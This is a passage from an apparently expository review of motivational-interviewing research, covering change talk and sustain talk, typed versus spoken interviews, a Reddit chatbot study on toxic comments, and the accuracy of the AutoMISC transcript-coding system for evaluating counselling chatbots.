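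The number of commitment statements, whether for or against change, didn't predict outcomes. Amrhein's finding was about the strength of commitment, so this result doesn't refute it. Clients also seldom say outright that they will keep using drugs, so these studies could easily have missed an effect of such statements. Coders did not always agree on the finer categories. Among the studies that reported agreement, 44% had poor agreement on sustain talk coded as "other" and 27% on statements of inability.

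This favours using total sustain talk for chatbot transcripts. It correlated more strongly with later behaviour than any subtype did, and coders don't have to distinguish reasons from needs.

### Longer sessions contain more of everything

In the 2018 analysis, counsellors who used more MI-consistent techniques heard more change talk (.55) but also more sustain talk (.40). The second result conflicts with the technical hypothesis, according to which skilful counselling should reduce sustain talk.

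Part of the correlation between reflections and both kinds of client talk arises because longer sessions contain more of each. Suppose a counsellor always makes one reflection a minute, and clients always produce one utterance of change talk a minute and one of sustain talk every two minutes, whatever the counsellor does. A 20-minute session will contain 20 reflections, 20 utterances of change talk and 10 of sustain talk, and a 60-minute session will contain 60, 60 and 30. Across sessions of different lengths, reflections will correlate perfectly with both kinds of talk, even though they influence neither.

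Magill and colleagues accept that session length could explain part of the correlation but not all of it. Comparing proportions avoids this problem and lowers the correlation to .11. Similarly, in their 2014 paper, the link between MI-consistent behaviour and change talk was .52 in studies that correlated session totals, but .09 in studies that looked at what clients said immediately after the behaviour. For sustain talk, the figures were .24 and −.01.

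This also explains most of the apparent jump from .26 to .55 between the two papers. The 2014 figure mixes both kinds of study, while the 2018 figure is based only on session totals. Comparing chatbots by total counts would have the same problem, because a model that keeps users talking longer will have higher counts for every code.

### What clients say next

The smaller figures come from *sequential analysis*. Researchers keep the coded utterances in order, find every instance of one kind of counsellor remark, and calculate how often each kind of client talk comes next. The result is a conditional probability, such as the chance of change talk given that the counsellor has just asked an open question.

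Dobber, Latour and colleagues (2020), in *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence*, applied this to 66 Dutch sessions with 14 patients who had schizophrenia or a related disorder and had relapsed after stopping their antipsychotic medication. The target behaviour was taking the medication, so "I stay well on the tablets" would be change talk and "they make me fat and tired" would be sustain talk. Coders labelled more than 6,000 therapist statements and a similar number from patients. The table shows the percentages for what patients said next.

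| What the therapist had just done | Change talk | Sustain talk | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about taking medication | 69 | 4 | 27 |
| Asked about not taking it | 8 | 58 | 35 |
| Asked about both sides | 36 | 19 | 45 |
| Asked about something else | 2 | 1 | 96 |
| Reflected a point in favour of medication | 74 | 2 | 24 |
| Reflected a point against it | 5 | 67 | 29 |
| Reflected both sides | 29 | 24 | 47 |
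| Reflected something else | 1 | 1 | 98 |
| Affirmed, supported, stressed the patient's control or asked permission | 6 | 4 | 90 |
| Confronted, ordered, warned, gave an opinion or advised without permission | 7 | 4 | 90 |
| Did anything else | 7 | 6 | 87 |

Replies varied greatly with the direction of the therapist's question or reflection. Patients replied with change talk about three times in four after a therapist reflected a point in favour of medication, compared with one time in twenty after a therapist reflected a point against it.

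Change talk followed only 6% of the remarks that MI recommends for building confidence and respecting autonomy, about the same rate as after confrontation and unrequested advice. Dobber and colleagues had expected a higher rate. A 2026 study of a programme for substance use, *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability*, has a similar result. Clients responded with change talk to 11% of remarks in the corresponding MI-consistent category. This happened 44 times, and 43 would be expected by chance. Here too, questions and reflections elicited the kind of talk they were aimed at.

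Evaluators of chatbots should therefore code whether the model's questions and reflections invite change talk or sustain talk. Asking a drinker what they enjoy about wine will probably elicit sustain talk, even in a neutral tone.

These percentages don't measure how much a therapist's reflection affects what the patient says next, though. Therapists reflect what patients have just said, so a reflection in favour of medication usually comes when the patient is already speaking well of it. The patient might well have continued to do so if the therapist had only nodded. Sequential analysis shows that one remark came before another, but the patient's mood may have produced both.

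The quality of the talk also varied. Dobber and colleagues describe therapists extracting change talk with questions like "You're sleeping well, aren't you, on these medications?" They considered the resulting talk too poor to count as a potential active ingredient of the therapy. Because two of the five therapists conducted 47 of the 66 sessions, the table may partly reflect those two therapists' habits.

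### Why a lecture can score better than a good interview

*Which Individual Therapist Behaviors Elicit Client Change Talk and Sustain Talk* (Apodaca, Jackson and colleagues, 2016) used the same method on sessions with 92 American college students whose university had sent them to counselling about their drinking. After MI-consistent therapist remarks, students responded with change talk 38% of the time and sustain talk 17% of the time. After remarks that MI neither recommends nor discourages, such as closed questions and information, the figures were 21% and 7%.

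So good technique got students talking both for and against changing their drinking. MI counsellors intend this, since people with mixed feelings have two sides to explore. The sessions also included an exercise on the pros and cons of alcohol, and asking students for the pros elicits sustain talk.

Scoring counsellors on a raw count of sustain talk would penalise them for this. Open questions led to sustain talk 20% of the time and giving information only 6%, so a counsellor could lower the count by reciting facts about alcohol. Using percent change talk doesn't solve the problem. From the counts that Apodaca and colleagues report, it is 69% after MI-consistent remarks and 75% after the neutral ones. Across whole sessions in this sample, a higher share of MI-consistent behaviour was also correlated with a *lower* percentage of change talk (−.24), although the pooled correlation is slightly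 positive.

A chatbot that answers every mention of drinking with a paragraph of health information could therefore score better on both measures than one that asks the user good questions. Comparing the amount of neutral talk would help reveal this, because 79% of students' replies to information were not about changing their drinking.

Affirmation was the exception. When therapists said something appreciative about the student, change talk followed 40% of the time and sustain talk only 5%. Apodaca and colleagues suggest that affirmations tend to acknowledge a client's change talk or other qualities that support change. In the Dutch sessions, affirmations belonged to the group of counsellor behaviours that was mostly followed by neutral talk, so their effect may depend on whether the counsellor affirms something that supports change, such as a decision to cut down, or something that doesn't,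 such as a taste in whisky.

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether MI-consistent remarks increase sustain talk, perhaps partly because they sorted remarks differently. Apodaca and colleagues note that Moyers and Martin (2006), who found less sustain talk after MI-consistent remarks, classed open questions as neutral. Gaume and colleagues, who found more, classed them as MI-consistent. Open questions drew the most sustain talk of any behaviour in the student sessions, so reclassifying them could change the result.

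### Cause or symptom

As with Amrhein's result, all the correlations between talk and later behaviour could arise because talk only reflects motivation the client already had. Sustain talk would then predict harmful behaviour without contributing to it.

Some evidence on timing fits this reading. Magill and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which clients who later used drugs or alcohol produced more sustain talk than other clients early in the session, when the counsellor had had little time to influence them. But Magill and colleagues also suggest that sustain talk later in a session may arise from how the conversation is going. A total count of sustain talk would not distinguish between the two kinds.

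Experiments can test whether counsellors influence client talk, and the 1993 trial of listening and confrontational styles is strong evidence that they do. Random assignment should have spread determined and reluctant drinkers evenly between the two groups, so existing motivation is unlikely to explain the large difference in how the groups talked.

In a 2010 experiment, Glynn and Moyers had counsellors alternate between attending to change talk and not attending to it with the same client. If a client's change talk rises and falls with the counsellor's attention, a fixed level of motivation can't explain the pattern. In a randomised trial published in 2017, Moyers and colleagues trained clinicians to influence client language, which tests whether the skill can be taught.

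A chatbot study could easily copy the on-off design by changing the model's instructions partway through a conversation. The design's main weakness is carry-over. If the first stretch has a lasting effect on the user, their talk will not return to where it started when the instructions change back, and the comparison will understate the model's influence.

These findings do not establish that changing how people talk changes their behaviour. A model could reduce sustain talk by changing the subject, and the user might still drink just as much.

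Singla, Hollon and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials*, tried to trace the sequence from counsellor skill to client talk to later drinking in 50 men in Goa, India. The men had joined a trial of counselling, based partly on MI, for harmful drinking. One group of raters scored the counsellor's skill in the first session, and another counted each man's change talk and sustain talk in the second. Three months after each man joined the trial, interviewers asked about his drinking.

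Men who produced less sustain talk in the second session drank less later, but change talk again did not predict their drinking. The two kinds of talk were almost uncorrelated (−.08), so men who argued strongly for change were not noticeably less likely to argue against it. Singla and colleagues also estimated that general skills, such as warmth and empathy, reduced drinking by reducing sustain talk.

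Because the researchers measured skills, talk and drinking in that order, later drinking could not have influenced the earlier talk. The rival reading is still possible, because they adjusted for how severe each man's drinking problem was at the start but not for how much he wanted to stop. A man who wanted to stop could have made his counsellor look skilful in the first session, said little in favour of drinking in the second, and cut down afterwards. The direct link between general skills and sustain talk was also not statistically significant in their regression, even at a lenient threshold of 10%. The sample was not typical of the trial either, because they had chosen 25 men who had recovered and 25 who had not.

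A convincing test of the second link would have to change what clients say without changing anything else about the counselling, which is very hard to do. A counsellor who stops confronting a client changes the client's talk, but also the client's trust in the counsellor and willingness to hear advice, and any of these could affect drinking. Dobber and colleagues say that showing causation requires, among other things, a strong association, a dose-response relationship and experimental evidence, and that their own study established only the order of events.

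The studies are least informative about counsellors who make things worse, which is the case that matters most for chatbots. Counsellors in clinical trials rarely misbehave. In the student sessions, only 69 of about 16,500 therapist utterances were MI-inconsistent, none was a confrontation, and all came from therapists who were trying to reduce drinking. No counsellor in these trials set out to help a client defend a harmful habit, so we can't use the pooled correlations to estimate how much it would matter if a model did.

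## What people did after typed conversations about cannabis and toxic comments

The weak link between sustain talk and later behaviour in the pooled studies was measured in spoken counselling, but people mostly type to chatbots. Typing could change what people say, how reliably coders can label it and whether it predicts what they do later. Few researchers have both coded typed conversations and checked what people did afterwards. The clearest comparison of the two formats is a randomised trial with students who were undecided about cannabis.

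### The same interview, spoken and typed

*Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants’ Language* describes interviews with 150 students at an American university in 2015. All had mixed feelings about how much cannabis they used, or about not using it. Nearly a third had never tried it. For them, "I will not try marijuana" counted as change talk and "I want to try marijuana" as sustain talk.

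The researchers randomly assigned 75 students to a face-to-face interview and 75 to an interview by instant message, but a software fault meant that three of the messaging group were interviewed face to face. The others in that group typed to a person in the next room whom they never met. All interviewers used the same four-page script, with equal numbers of questions about the benefits and costs of cannabis. They reflected back what students said and showed empathy, as a motivational interviewing counsellor would, but did not steer students towards using less. The students had not sought treatment, and many states were legalising the drug. The trial therefore tested the effect of typing with a neutral human interviewer.

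Two coders worked from transcripts of spoken and typed interviews. To hide the format, assistants deleted every "um" from the spoken interviews and every emoji from the typed ones. The coders then independently labelled each utterance under Amrhein's rules and rated its strength from −5 to +5. On 120 transcripts, their agreement (the intraclass correlation) was 0.78 for categories and 0.84 for strength. So coders can label transcripts fairly consistently without audio, although Miller and colleagues ruled out coding from transcripts alone. The coders may still agree on a wrong label if both misread the same sarcastic remark.

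Splitting the text into utterances was harder. A senior team member had already done this for those 120 transcripts. For the other 30, the coders in each pair made their own divisions, and one might include an opening phrase such as "That evening" that the other left out. The researchers could not decide when two divisions counted as the same, so they gave up measuring agreement on them.

The typed interviews took three times as long as the spoken ones (38 minutes against 13), but students typed only about 1,000 words and 50 utterances on average, compared with 2,000 words and 98 utterances in speech. Utterances averaged about 20 words in both formats. The table shows medians for the four most common codes, first as counts and then as shares of everything the student said.

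| Code | Spoken, count | Typed, count | Spoken, share | Typed, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons to use less or not start | 19 | 8 | 21% | 19% |
| Commitment to use less or not start | 7 | 3.5 | 7% | 7% |
| Reasons to use | 21 | 13.5 | 27% | 28% |
| Commitment to use | 11 | 7 | 13% | 14% |

All four counts were significantly lower in the typed interviews. The shares hardly differed, and the researchers concluded that the two formats elicit similar amounts of change talk and sustain talk relative to how much people say. The evidence is weaker for sustain talk. Its overall share was slightly higher in typed interviews (P = .05), where students' reasons also leaned slightly more towards using cannabis. Neither difference passed the researchers' correction for multiple tests, but a trial of this size could miss a modest shift. Typing itself may therefore lower percent change talk a little,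 which could affect comparisons between a typed chatbot and spoken counselling.

### Whether typed talk predicted later use

Two months later, 112 of the students reported how often they had used cannabis since the interview. Average use did not differ significantly between the formats. Across both groups, commitment strength was almost unrelated to later use once the researchers controlled for earlier use (a correlation of .03).

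Among students interviewed face to face, each extra point of commitment strength was associated with about 19% less cannabis use (P = .08), while among those who typed, it was associated with about 14% more (P = .35). The paper's abstract gives P = .16 for the typed group, but the coefficient and its standard error imply .35. Neither association was significant, but the difference between them was (P = .007), and it remained significant when the researchers left out students who had never used cannabis.

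The trial provides no evidence that typed commitment predicts behaviour, but it is too early to conclude that typed commitment is worthless. The estimate for typed interviews is compatible with anything from 13% less cannabis use per point of commitment strength to 50% more. Coders agreed less on the strength of commitment (0.60) than on the strength of any other category, and noisy ratings make any real link look weaker. The researchers also averaged commitment strength over the whole interview, which hides a change of mind towards the end. They suggest that interviews without a push towards change may elicit little firm commitment in either format. Evaluators still should not assume that typed commitment predicts behaviour just because spoken commitment sometimes has.

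In *Engagement With Motivational Interviewing and Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Components*, Mujcic, Linke and colleagues (2020) used CLEAR to code what 410 people typed into a British self-help website for drinkers. The sample was larger, but there was no conversation. Drinkers whose answers contained a higher percentage of change talk drank less three months later. Each additional ten percentage points was associated with about 1.7 fewer units of alcohol a week, in a group that averaged 37. But a few people drink very large amounts, which skews the data, and the link was no longer significant when the researchers used two methods better suited to skewed data.

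The two coders agreed almost perfectly (kappas of 0.91 or more), probably because the website asked users to list the pros and cons of drinking, which sorted many of the remarks before coding began. Users wrote entries such as "I enjoy the taste" and "It's bloody expensive!" About two thirds of the change talk came from the lists of cons, and nearly nine tenths of the sustain talk came from the lists of pros. Free conversation is likely to be harder to code because the remarks are not sorted in advance.

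### Chatbots and toxic comments on Reddit

The students typed to a person, but in *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), chatbots talked to people who had not asked for help, and the researchers then tracked what those people posted. Between August 2023 and April 2024, they contacted 7,393 users of seven Reddit communities. Each user had posted a comment that moderators had removed and a program had scored as toxic. Of these users, 893 (12%) agreed to take part without pay. The researchers randomly assigned 553 to a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and 340 to a control group that had no conversation.

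In the first wave, the chatbot quoted the removed comment and asked, "Why do you think you wrote that?" It then tried to explain why the comment was inappropriate, and some versions did so by telling stories or citing the community's norms. Many users found this condescending. For the second wave, the researchers made the chatbot more casual and told it not to dwell on specific comments. It opened by asking either what makes online conversations productive or whether the user had ever behaved online in ways they weren't proud of.

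Most conversations were short, with a median of three messages from each side. About one in six users assigned to a chatbot never answered its first question.

Foote and colleagues developed their own codebook from 150 of the conversations instead of using the MISC. They then labelled hostility and self-reflection in every conversation in which the user had answered. From the first wave to the second, the share of reflective conversations rose from 12% to 34%, and the share of hostile ones fell from 29% to 11%. This resembles the 1993 trial with problem drinkers, in which listening produced more change talk and less resistance than confrontation did. But the second wave also used a gentler invitation, which only 9% of users accepted, compared with 20% in the first wave, so it may have attracted more cooperative people.

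Some users said they wanted to change. One called the conversation cathartic and promised to try to "spread less toxicity online". A MISC coder would record this as change talk if the target behaviour is posting fewer toxic comments. Another user admitted to enjoying venting "from the safety of a keyboard", which shows self-awareness but is sustain talk. Foote and colleagues' reflective category includes both kinds of statement, so it is a poor substitute for a count of change talk.

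### What the Reddit users did next

The researchers compared each user's comments in the four weeks before and after the removal. They also recorded whether moderators removed further comments in the later period and, in the second wave, whether Reddit suspended the account. The table shows the estimated effect of being assigned to any chatbot, with 95% confidence intervals. Negative estimates mean better outcomes among users assigned to a chatbot.

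| Outcome | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity of comments (standard deviations) | −0.09 (−0.32 to 0.15) | 0.05 (−0.13 to 0.22) |
| Share of comments that were toxic (standard deviations) | −0.04 (−0.28 to 0.19) | 0.03 (−0.15 to 0.20) |
| Another comment removed (percentage points) | −2.4 (−13.2 to 8.4) | 0.2 (−8.0 to 8.5) |
| Account suspended (percentage points) | – | −0.8 (−6.3 to 4.6) |

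None of these effects is significant, and neither are those for any single version of the chatbot.

How much this rules out depends on how large an effect it was reasonable to expect. The cannabis researchers cite a meta-analysis of 119 studies in which MI outperformed alternative treatments by 0.22 standard deviations. If the chatbots had reduced average toxicity by that much, the first wave would have had slightly less than a 50% chance of a significant result, and the second about a two-in-three chance. The first wave could therefore have missed a useful effect. The second is more informative because its interval excludes reductions larger than 0.13 standard deviations.

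An effect limited to reflective users would be much harder to detect. Only about 17% of the people assigned to a chatbot had a reflective conversation. If all of them had cut their toxicity by half a standard deviation and nobody else had changed, the group average would have fallen by about 0.09 standard deviations.

Foote and colleagues therefore also compared users within the chatbot groups. Users with reflective conversations did not improve more than the rest, as they should have if expressing regret or a wish to change predicted better behaviour. Their comments became slightly more toxic relative to other users' in both waves, by 0.12 and 0.06 standard deviations, though neither difference was significant. Hostile conversations did not predict significantly worse behaviour either, and in the first wave hostile users improved slightly more than others. The confidence intervals don't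 rule out an advantage of 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations for reflective users. The comparison also isn't randomised, because users chose how to respond.

### Why remorse might not lead to better behaviour

Foote and colleagues suggest that some users may have wanted to look good to the researchers or the chatbot, just as a client may tell a counsellor what the counsellor wants to hear. Others may have been sincere but unable to follow through. Many already knew their comments were wrong, so they would have learned little from a conversation that helped them see this.

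Another compelling possibility, according to the researchers, is that the people who reflected seldom posted toxic comments anyway and so had little room to improve. Consistent with this, users with a more toxic history were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot, but a milder history did not significantly predict a reflective conversation. There was also plenty of room to improve on one measure. According to the researchers' models, moderators removed at least one more comment from roughly 60 to 70% of the control group within four weeks, though not necessarily for toxicity.

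Neither reflective nor hostile users changed noticeably, so Foote and colleagues doubt that the chatbots helped some people but antagonised others enough to cancel out the effect. They also accept that users may have become kinder in ways that a toxicity score doesn't measure.

We can't tell from the data which explanation is right. An evaluator who read only the second-wave transcripts, without comparing users to the control group, might well have mistakenly judged the chatbot a success, because a third of users examined their behaviour and some of them promised to do better.

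### Typed change talk among gamblers

The Reddit conversations were brief, whereas members of an online self-help group may post for years. Yokotani (2021), in *A Change Talk Model for Abstinence*, collected 1.63 million short passages by 1,892 people from anonymous Japanese chat meetings for gamblers, and trained a program to label them. One passage that the program labelled as change talk begins "Day 5 achieved" and says the writer has been posting less but still hasn't gambled, which in MISC terms is taking steps. Such progress reports are a natural form of change talk in a group where members count their days of abstinence.

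The program's precision and recall were both 0.94, but these scores probably overstate how well it works. Half of its training material came from examples in MI manuals, which Yokotani adapted by swapping in 17 kinds of gambling and three Japanese forms of "you". One sentence could therefore appear in 51 versions. If some versions were in the training set and others in the test set, the program could score well because the test sentences were nearly identical to ones it was trained on. It also gave one label to every two sentences, so if a writer argued for gambling in one and against it in the other, the label would capture only one of those arguments.

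Yokotani compared 267 gamblers who had abstained for at least three years, according to a self-reported counter on the site, with 1,625 who had not. Percent change talk was 74% among the abstinent gamblers and 68% among the others. The program's average estimate of how likely a passage was to be change talk was the same in both groups, but its estimate for sustain talk was lower among the abstinent gamblers. As in spoken counselling, sustain talk was more informative than change talk.

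Raw counts were misleading because abstinent gamblers wrote about four times as many passages. They produced more sustain talk as well as more change talk, and the number of sustain talk passages was *positively* correlated with abstinence (.18). Session length distorts counts of spoken talk in the same way.

Yokotani also built a model that used the two counts to tell abstinent gamblers from the others. It was right 85.6% of the time, while guessing that nobody was abstinent would have been right 85.9% of the time. The association between talk and abstinence is also hard to interpret as prediction, because people wrote some of the posts while they were already abstaining, and those posts may simply report the abstinence, such as a hundredth day without gambling.

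### A suicide-prevention helpline

In *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, Janssen, van Raak and colleagues (2022) coded chats from a Dutch helpline, which were closer to counselling sessions. They trained counsellors in MI and compared their chats with ones the same counsellors had held before the training. Visitors reported feeling less suicidal after both kinds of chat, with no significant difference between them.

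The counsellors mostly used MI-consistent techniques, but only about 40% of what visitors said for or against change was change talk, compared with a benchmark of 78% from another setting. The researchers suspect that the training was too short and that chat is too slow to leave time for drawing out change talk. They also doubt that the benchmark suits people in an emergency, who often need to describe their despair before they can talk about anything else. Visitors felt better on average after such chats, so a low percentage of change talk does not by itself mean that a conversation did harm.

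How a statement is coded also depends on the target behaviour. Janssen and colleagues point out that describing one's problems counts as sustain talk if the target is refraining from suicide, but might count as change talk if the target is seeking help.

Pellemans, Salmi and colleagues (2024) used 253 of the helpline's chats to train programs to apply the MI-SCOPE codes (*Automated Behavioral Coding to Enhance the Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing*). On visitors' messages, the best program agreed moderately with the human labels (kappa of 0.55). It did best on questions (F1 of 0.81), followed by sustain talk (0.74), change talk (0.66) and neutral messages (0.61). Most of its errors were neutral messages misclassified as talk about change, which is a problem in a long chat about many subjects.

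The simpler programs that the researchers tested treated negative words and negations such as "not" as signs of sustain talk. This clue is useful in a crisis chat, but it can mislead, because "I can't go on" and "I don't want to die" both contain a negation and only the first is sustain talk.

### What typing changes for an evaluator

The clearest difference between typed and spoken conversations is that people say less when they type. *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (2025) reports more than 20 utterances of change talk per session in transcripts of professional counselling, and fewer in typed chats with counselling programs. Its researchers think the likely reason is that the counselling was spoken. But their comparison is also between professionals and software, so the cannabis trial is better evidence that typing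 makes people say less.

Percent change talk is unreliable when a user types very little. Suppose each statement is equally likely to be change talk or sustain talk, independent of the others. With 40 statements, about what a student typed in the cannabis trial, the percentage would typically differ from 50% by around 8 points. With four statements, which is plausible for a Reddit user who sent three messages, it would typically differ by 25 points and could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Individual users' scores mean very little at that length, so an evaluator would have to pool many conversations.

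The unit of coding also becomes less clear. Pellemans and colleagues coded whole messages, Yokotani coded pairs of sentences, and the cannabis researchers coded single thoughts. A person who presses "enter" after every clause sends more messages than someone who writes in paragraphs, even if they express the same thoughts. Splitting by thought avoids this problem, but it requires trained people, who may not agree with each other, as the cannabis researchers found.

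Losing tone of voice matters most for short replies. When the Reddit chatbot offered one user advice on expressing concerns more constructively, the user answered "Sure!!!" Foote and colleagues thought the user took the advice well, and they may be right, but the reply could also be sarcastic. Evaluators can at least keep emojis, which the cannabis researchers had to delete.

Anonymity might make people more candid, but the evidence is mixed. The cannabis researchers cite a meta-analysis of 31 studies that found people disclosed more about themselves face to face than by computer, though the difference almost disappeared in true experiments. Anonymity also makes follow-up harder. Yokotani could not tell whether one gambler was using two names or two gamblers were sharing one.

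People may also worry less about being judged by software than by a person, which could make their sustain talk more honest. Yet several Reddit users thanked or complimented the chatbot, so some ordinary politeness seems to remain. A user who agrees to think about changing out of politeness will add to the change talk without meaning much by it. Evaluators could partly check for this by asking users about their intentions afterwards, on a form they know the chatbot will not see.

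## AutoMISC and earlier programs that code transcripts

People coded most of the conversations described so far, and the work is slow. *Rate My Therapist* (Xiao, Imel and colleagues, 2015) reports that 20 minutes of MI can take 85 minutes to code, including the coder's training, and mentions another estimate of 90 to 120 minutes. Anyone who wants to compare chatbots across thousands of conversations needs a program to do the coding and needs to know what mistakes it makes.

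### From topic models to prompted language models

The first programs relied on the words people used. In 2014, David Atkins and colleagues assessed counsellors from MI transcripts using topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur together. Someone still had to type up each session. A year later, Xiao and colleagues automated that step with speech recognition. Their program rated counsellors' empathy from the words recognised in 200 recordings, and its ratings correlated at 0.65 with human ones. Neural networks soon replaced these methods because they can learn from word order and the surrounding conversation. Michael Tanana and colleagues built one in 2015 to code both therapist and client talk. In *Observing Dialogue in Therapy* (2019), Cao, Tanana and colleagues forecast codes as well as assigning them.

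Neural networks need many labelled examples, but most counselling transcripts are confidential. Zixiu Wu and colleagues made examples easier to get in 2022 by releasing AnnoMI, a public dataset of 133 transcripts of demonstration videos. MI experts labelled each client turn as change talk, sustain talk or neutral. To check agreement, ten experts all labelled the same seven transcripts. Lim, Jung and Kim (2025) report in *Evaluating motivational interview quality using large language models and hidden Markov models* that the experts' kappa was 0.74 for therapist behaviour but only 0.47 for client talk. A program can't closely match every expert if the experts agree only moderately with each other.

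Two datasets from 2024 mark the move to language models. The MI-TAGS researchers trained a transformer, a neural network that has already learned from large amounts of general text, and reached a macro F1 of 0.72 on three client codes. The BiMISC researchers gave a large language model instructions and a few examples, without training it, and scored 0.68 on three client codes and 0.32 on ten. *Rethinking the Alignment of Psychotherapy Dialogue Generation with Motivational Interviewing Strategies* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2024) lists the ten codes, which include commitment, taking steps and reasons but no separate codes for desire, ability or need. *Chain-of-Interaction* (2024) also describes a prompting method, which uses the exchange between patient and therapist to code what the patient says. Most later teams have also used prompts, because they require no labelled training data and are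 easy to revise.

### How AutoMISC works

*Automated Coding of Counsellor and Client Behaviours in Motivational Interviewing Transcripts* (Ali, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoMISC, which applies the full MISC 2.5 scheme to both speakers. AutoMISC prompts a general-purpose language model at each step and has no training stage of its own. It performed best with OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

The first step splits each turn into utterances, using a prompt that includes the MISC definition of an utterance and four examples from the manual. Soliman Ali's (2025) thesis explains why splitting at full stops would not work. "I need help. I don't think I can do this on my own" is one utterance, but a counsellor's single sentence about a client's strong desire to quit and doubts about being able to is two.

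Next, the model gives each client utterance a coarse label of change talk, sustain talk or neutral, and explains its choice in a sentence or two. It should label the nightly drinker's "my liver results are bad" as change talk.

The model then gets a second prompt and chooses a fine label from only the subtypes of the coarse one. After "change talk", it can choose a reason to change or a desire to change, but not a reason to carry on. If the first step confuses change talk with sustain talk, the second step can't correct the error. Ali and colleagues compared this method with a one-step version that chooses directly from all 17 client codes. With GPT-4.1 and three earlier turns of context, the two-step version was right 76% of the time and the one-step version 70%.

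The *context window* is the number of earlier turns included in the prompt. Ali and colleagues tried eight sizes, from none to 20. On the three coarse client labels, GPT-4.1 was right 83% of the time with no context, 88% with three earlier turns and 90% with five, and longer windows did not help. They think context helps little with client talk because an utterance's direction is usually clear on its own. That is true of "I enjoy smoking", but the direction of a bare "yeah" depends on the message before it.

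AutoMISC's prompts have two gaps that matter for coding ordinary chatbot conversations. The client prompts refer to "the target behaviour" without naming it, and most of their examples are about smoking. A language model can easily infer the target in a session about quitting cigarettes, but if a user talks about drinking, a diet and a difficult job in the same chat, the evaluator will have to add the target to the prompt. The prompts also have no rule for one-word agreement. They class "following along with the counsellor" as neutral, but don't specify whether a "yeah" is following along or accepting the argument. An evaluator should write the strict or the lenient rule into the prompt, since the choice can change percent change talk considerably.

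### The reference labels and the results

Ali and colleagues tested AutoMISC against human labels of conversations between smokers and MIBot, a counselling chatbot that Mahmood, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers*. Three undergraduates and a graduate student, none with formal MI training, each labelled the same five conversations. They then spent two hours resolving their disagreements with experienced MI clinicians, and labelled five more conversations.

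The meeting seems to have improved agreement. Kappa among the four students rose from 0.66 to 0.74 on the three coarse client codes, and from 0.47 to 0.60 on the 17 fine ones. The ten conversations gave a reference set of 821 utterances with agreed labels, 580 from the chatbot and 241 from smokers.

The team later labelled 1,924 utterances from ten human counselling sessions in a separate collection. The table shows how often AutoMISC matched the human labels in each set, with macro F1 in brackets.

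| Labels | Chatbot sessions | Human counselling |
|---|---|---|
| Client, 3 codes | 88% (0.87) | 85% (0.70) |
| Client, 17 codes | 76% (0.41) | 80% (0.32) |
| Counsellor, 6 groups of codes | 82% (0.80) | 70% (0.67) |
| Counsellor, 19 codes | 68% (0.42) | 46% (0.35) |

About a fifth of the errors behind the drop to 46% for counsellors are trivial. In 115 cases, AutoMISC confused small talk, which MISC calls filler, with remarks like "mm-hmm" that encourage the client to go on. Its errors on MI-inconsistent behaviour, such as ordering or confronting, are more serious. The chatbot sessions contained only two examples of this behaviour, so they barely tested whether AutoMISC can detect it. The human sessions contained 107, of which AutoMISC put 59 (55%) in the right group and labelled another 24 as reflections. An evaluator who relied on AutoMISC to find chatbots that order or confront users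 would therefore miss many cases.

### Why accuracy and macro F1 disagree

Accuracy on the 17 client codes was higher for human counselling than for the chatbot sessions, but macro F1 was lower. This is because neutral talk made up 85% of client utterances in human counselling, where people interrupt each other and chat, compared with 52% in the chatbot sessions.

In human counselling, a program that labelled every client utterance neutral would have been right 85% of the time, compared with 80% for AutoMISC using 17 codes. With three codes, AutoMISC labelled 755 of 885 utterances correctly, one fewer than the all-neutral program would have. Macro F1 on three codes shows a much larger difference, with 0.70 for AutoMISC and 0.31 for the all-neutral program. Kappa is also more informative than accuracy. It falls from 0.81 on the chatbot sessions to 0.55 on human counselling when calculated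 from AutoMISC's published counts for the three client codes.

The macro F1 of 0.41 on the 17 codes, by contrast, makes AutoMISC look worse than it is. Four of the codes, including the need to change and commitment to carrying on, never occur in the human labels for the chatbot sessions. AutoMISC couldn't score on those codes, but each still counts as a zero in the average. The average over the 13 codes that do occur is 0.54.

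Even that figure is unreliable, because nine of the 13 codes have ten examples or fewer. AutoMISC correctly labelled four of the six statements of commitment to change, but with so few examples, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 90%. This reference set therefore can't show whether AutoMISC is good enough to search for commitment, the subtype that interested Amrhein and colleagues most.

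### How far to trust the 88%

The three coarse codes have more examples, and for many evaluations they would be enough. Here is how AutoMISC labelled the smokers' 241 utterances.

| Human label | Program: change | Program: sustain | Program: neutral | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change talk (73) | 68 | 0 | 5 | 93% |
| Sustain talk (43) | 0 | 33 | 10 | 77% |
| Neutral (125) | 10 | 3 | 112 | 90% |

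AutoMISC never coded change talk as sustain talk or the reverse, but it missed nearly a quarter of the sustain talk, the kind that predicted later behaviour in the pooled studies. Sustain talk was the rarest of the three categories, so these misses had little effect on the overall figure of 88%. In transcripts of human counselling, AutoMISC found 25 of 40 instances of sustain talk (63%).

The sample also has only 43 instances of sustain talk, so the true detection rate could easily be anywhere between 62% and 87%. The real uncertainty is larger because the utterances came from only ten smokers, and one person with an unusual way of writing could affect the result.

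Ali and colleagues also revised their prompts after comparing the program's labels with the same 821 utterances that they later used to test it, which could inflate its scores. The effect on the client scores is probably limited, since the two problems they describe fixing both concerned counsellor codes: telling open questions from closed ones, and recognising when a client had given permission for advice. They also reported the best of 64 combinations of model, context window and one-step or two-step labelling. This makes little difference for the coarse client codes, because GPT-4.1 scored between 83% and 90% with every window. The human counselling sessions are a fairer test of the prompts, although the researchers again picked the best combination after seeing the scores.

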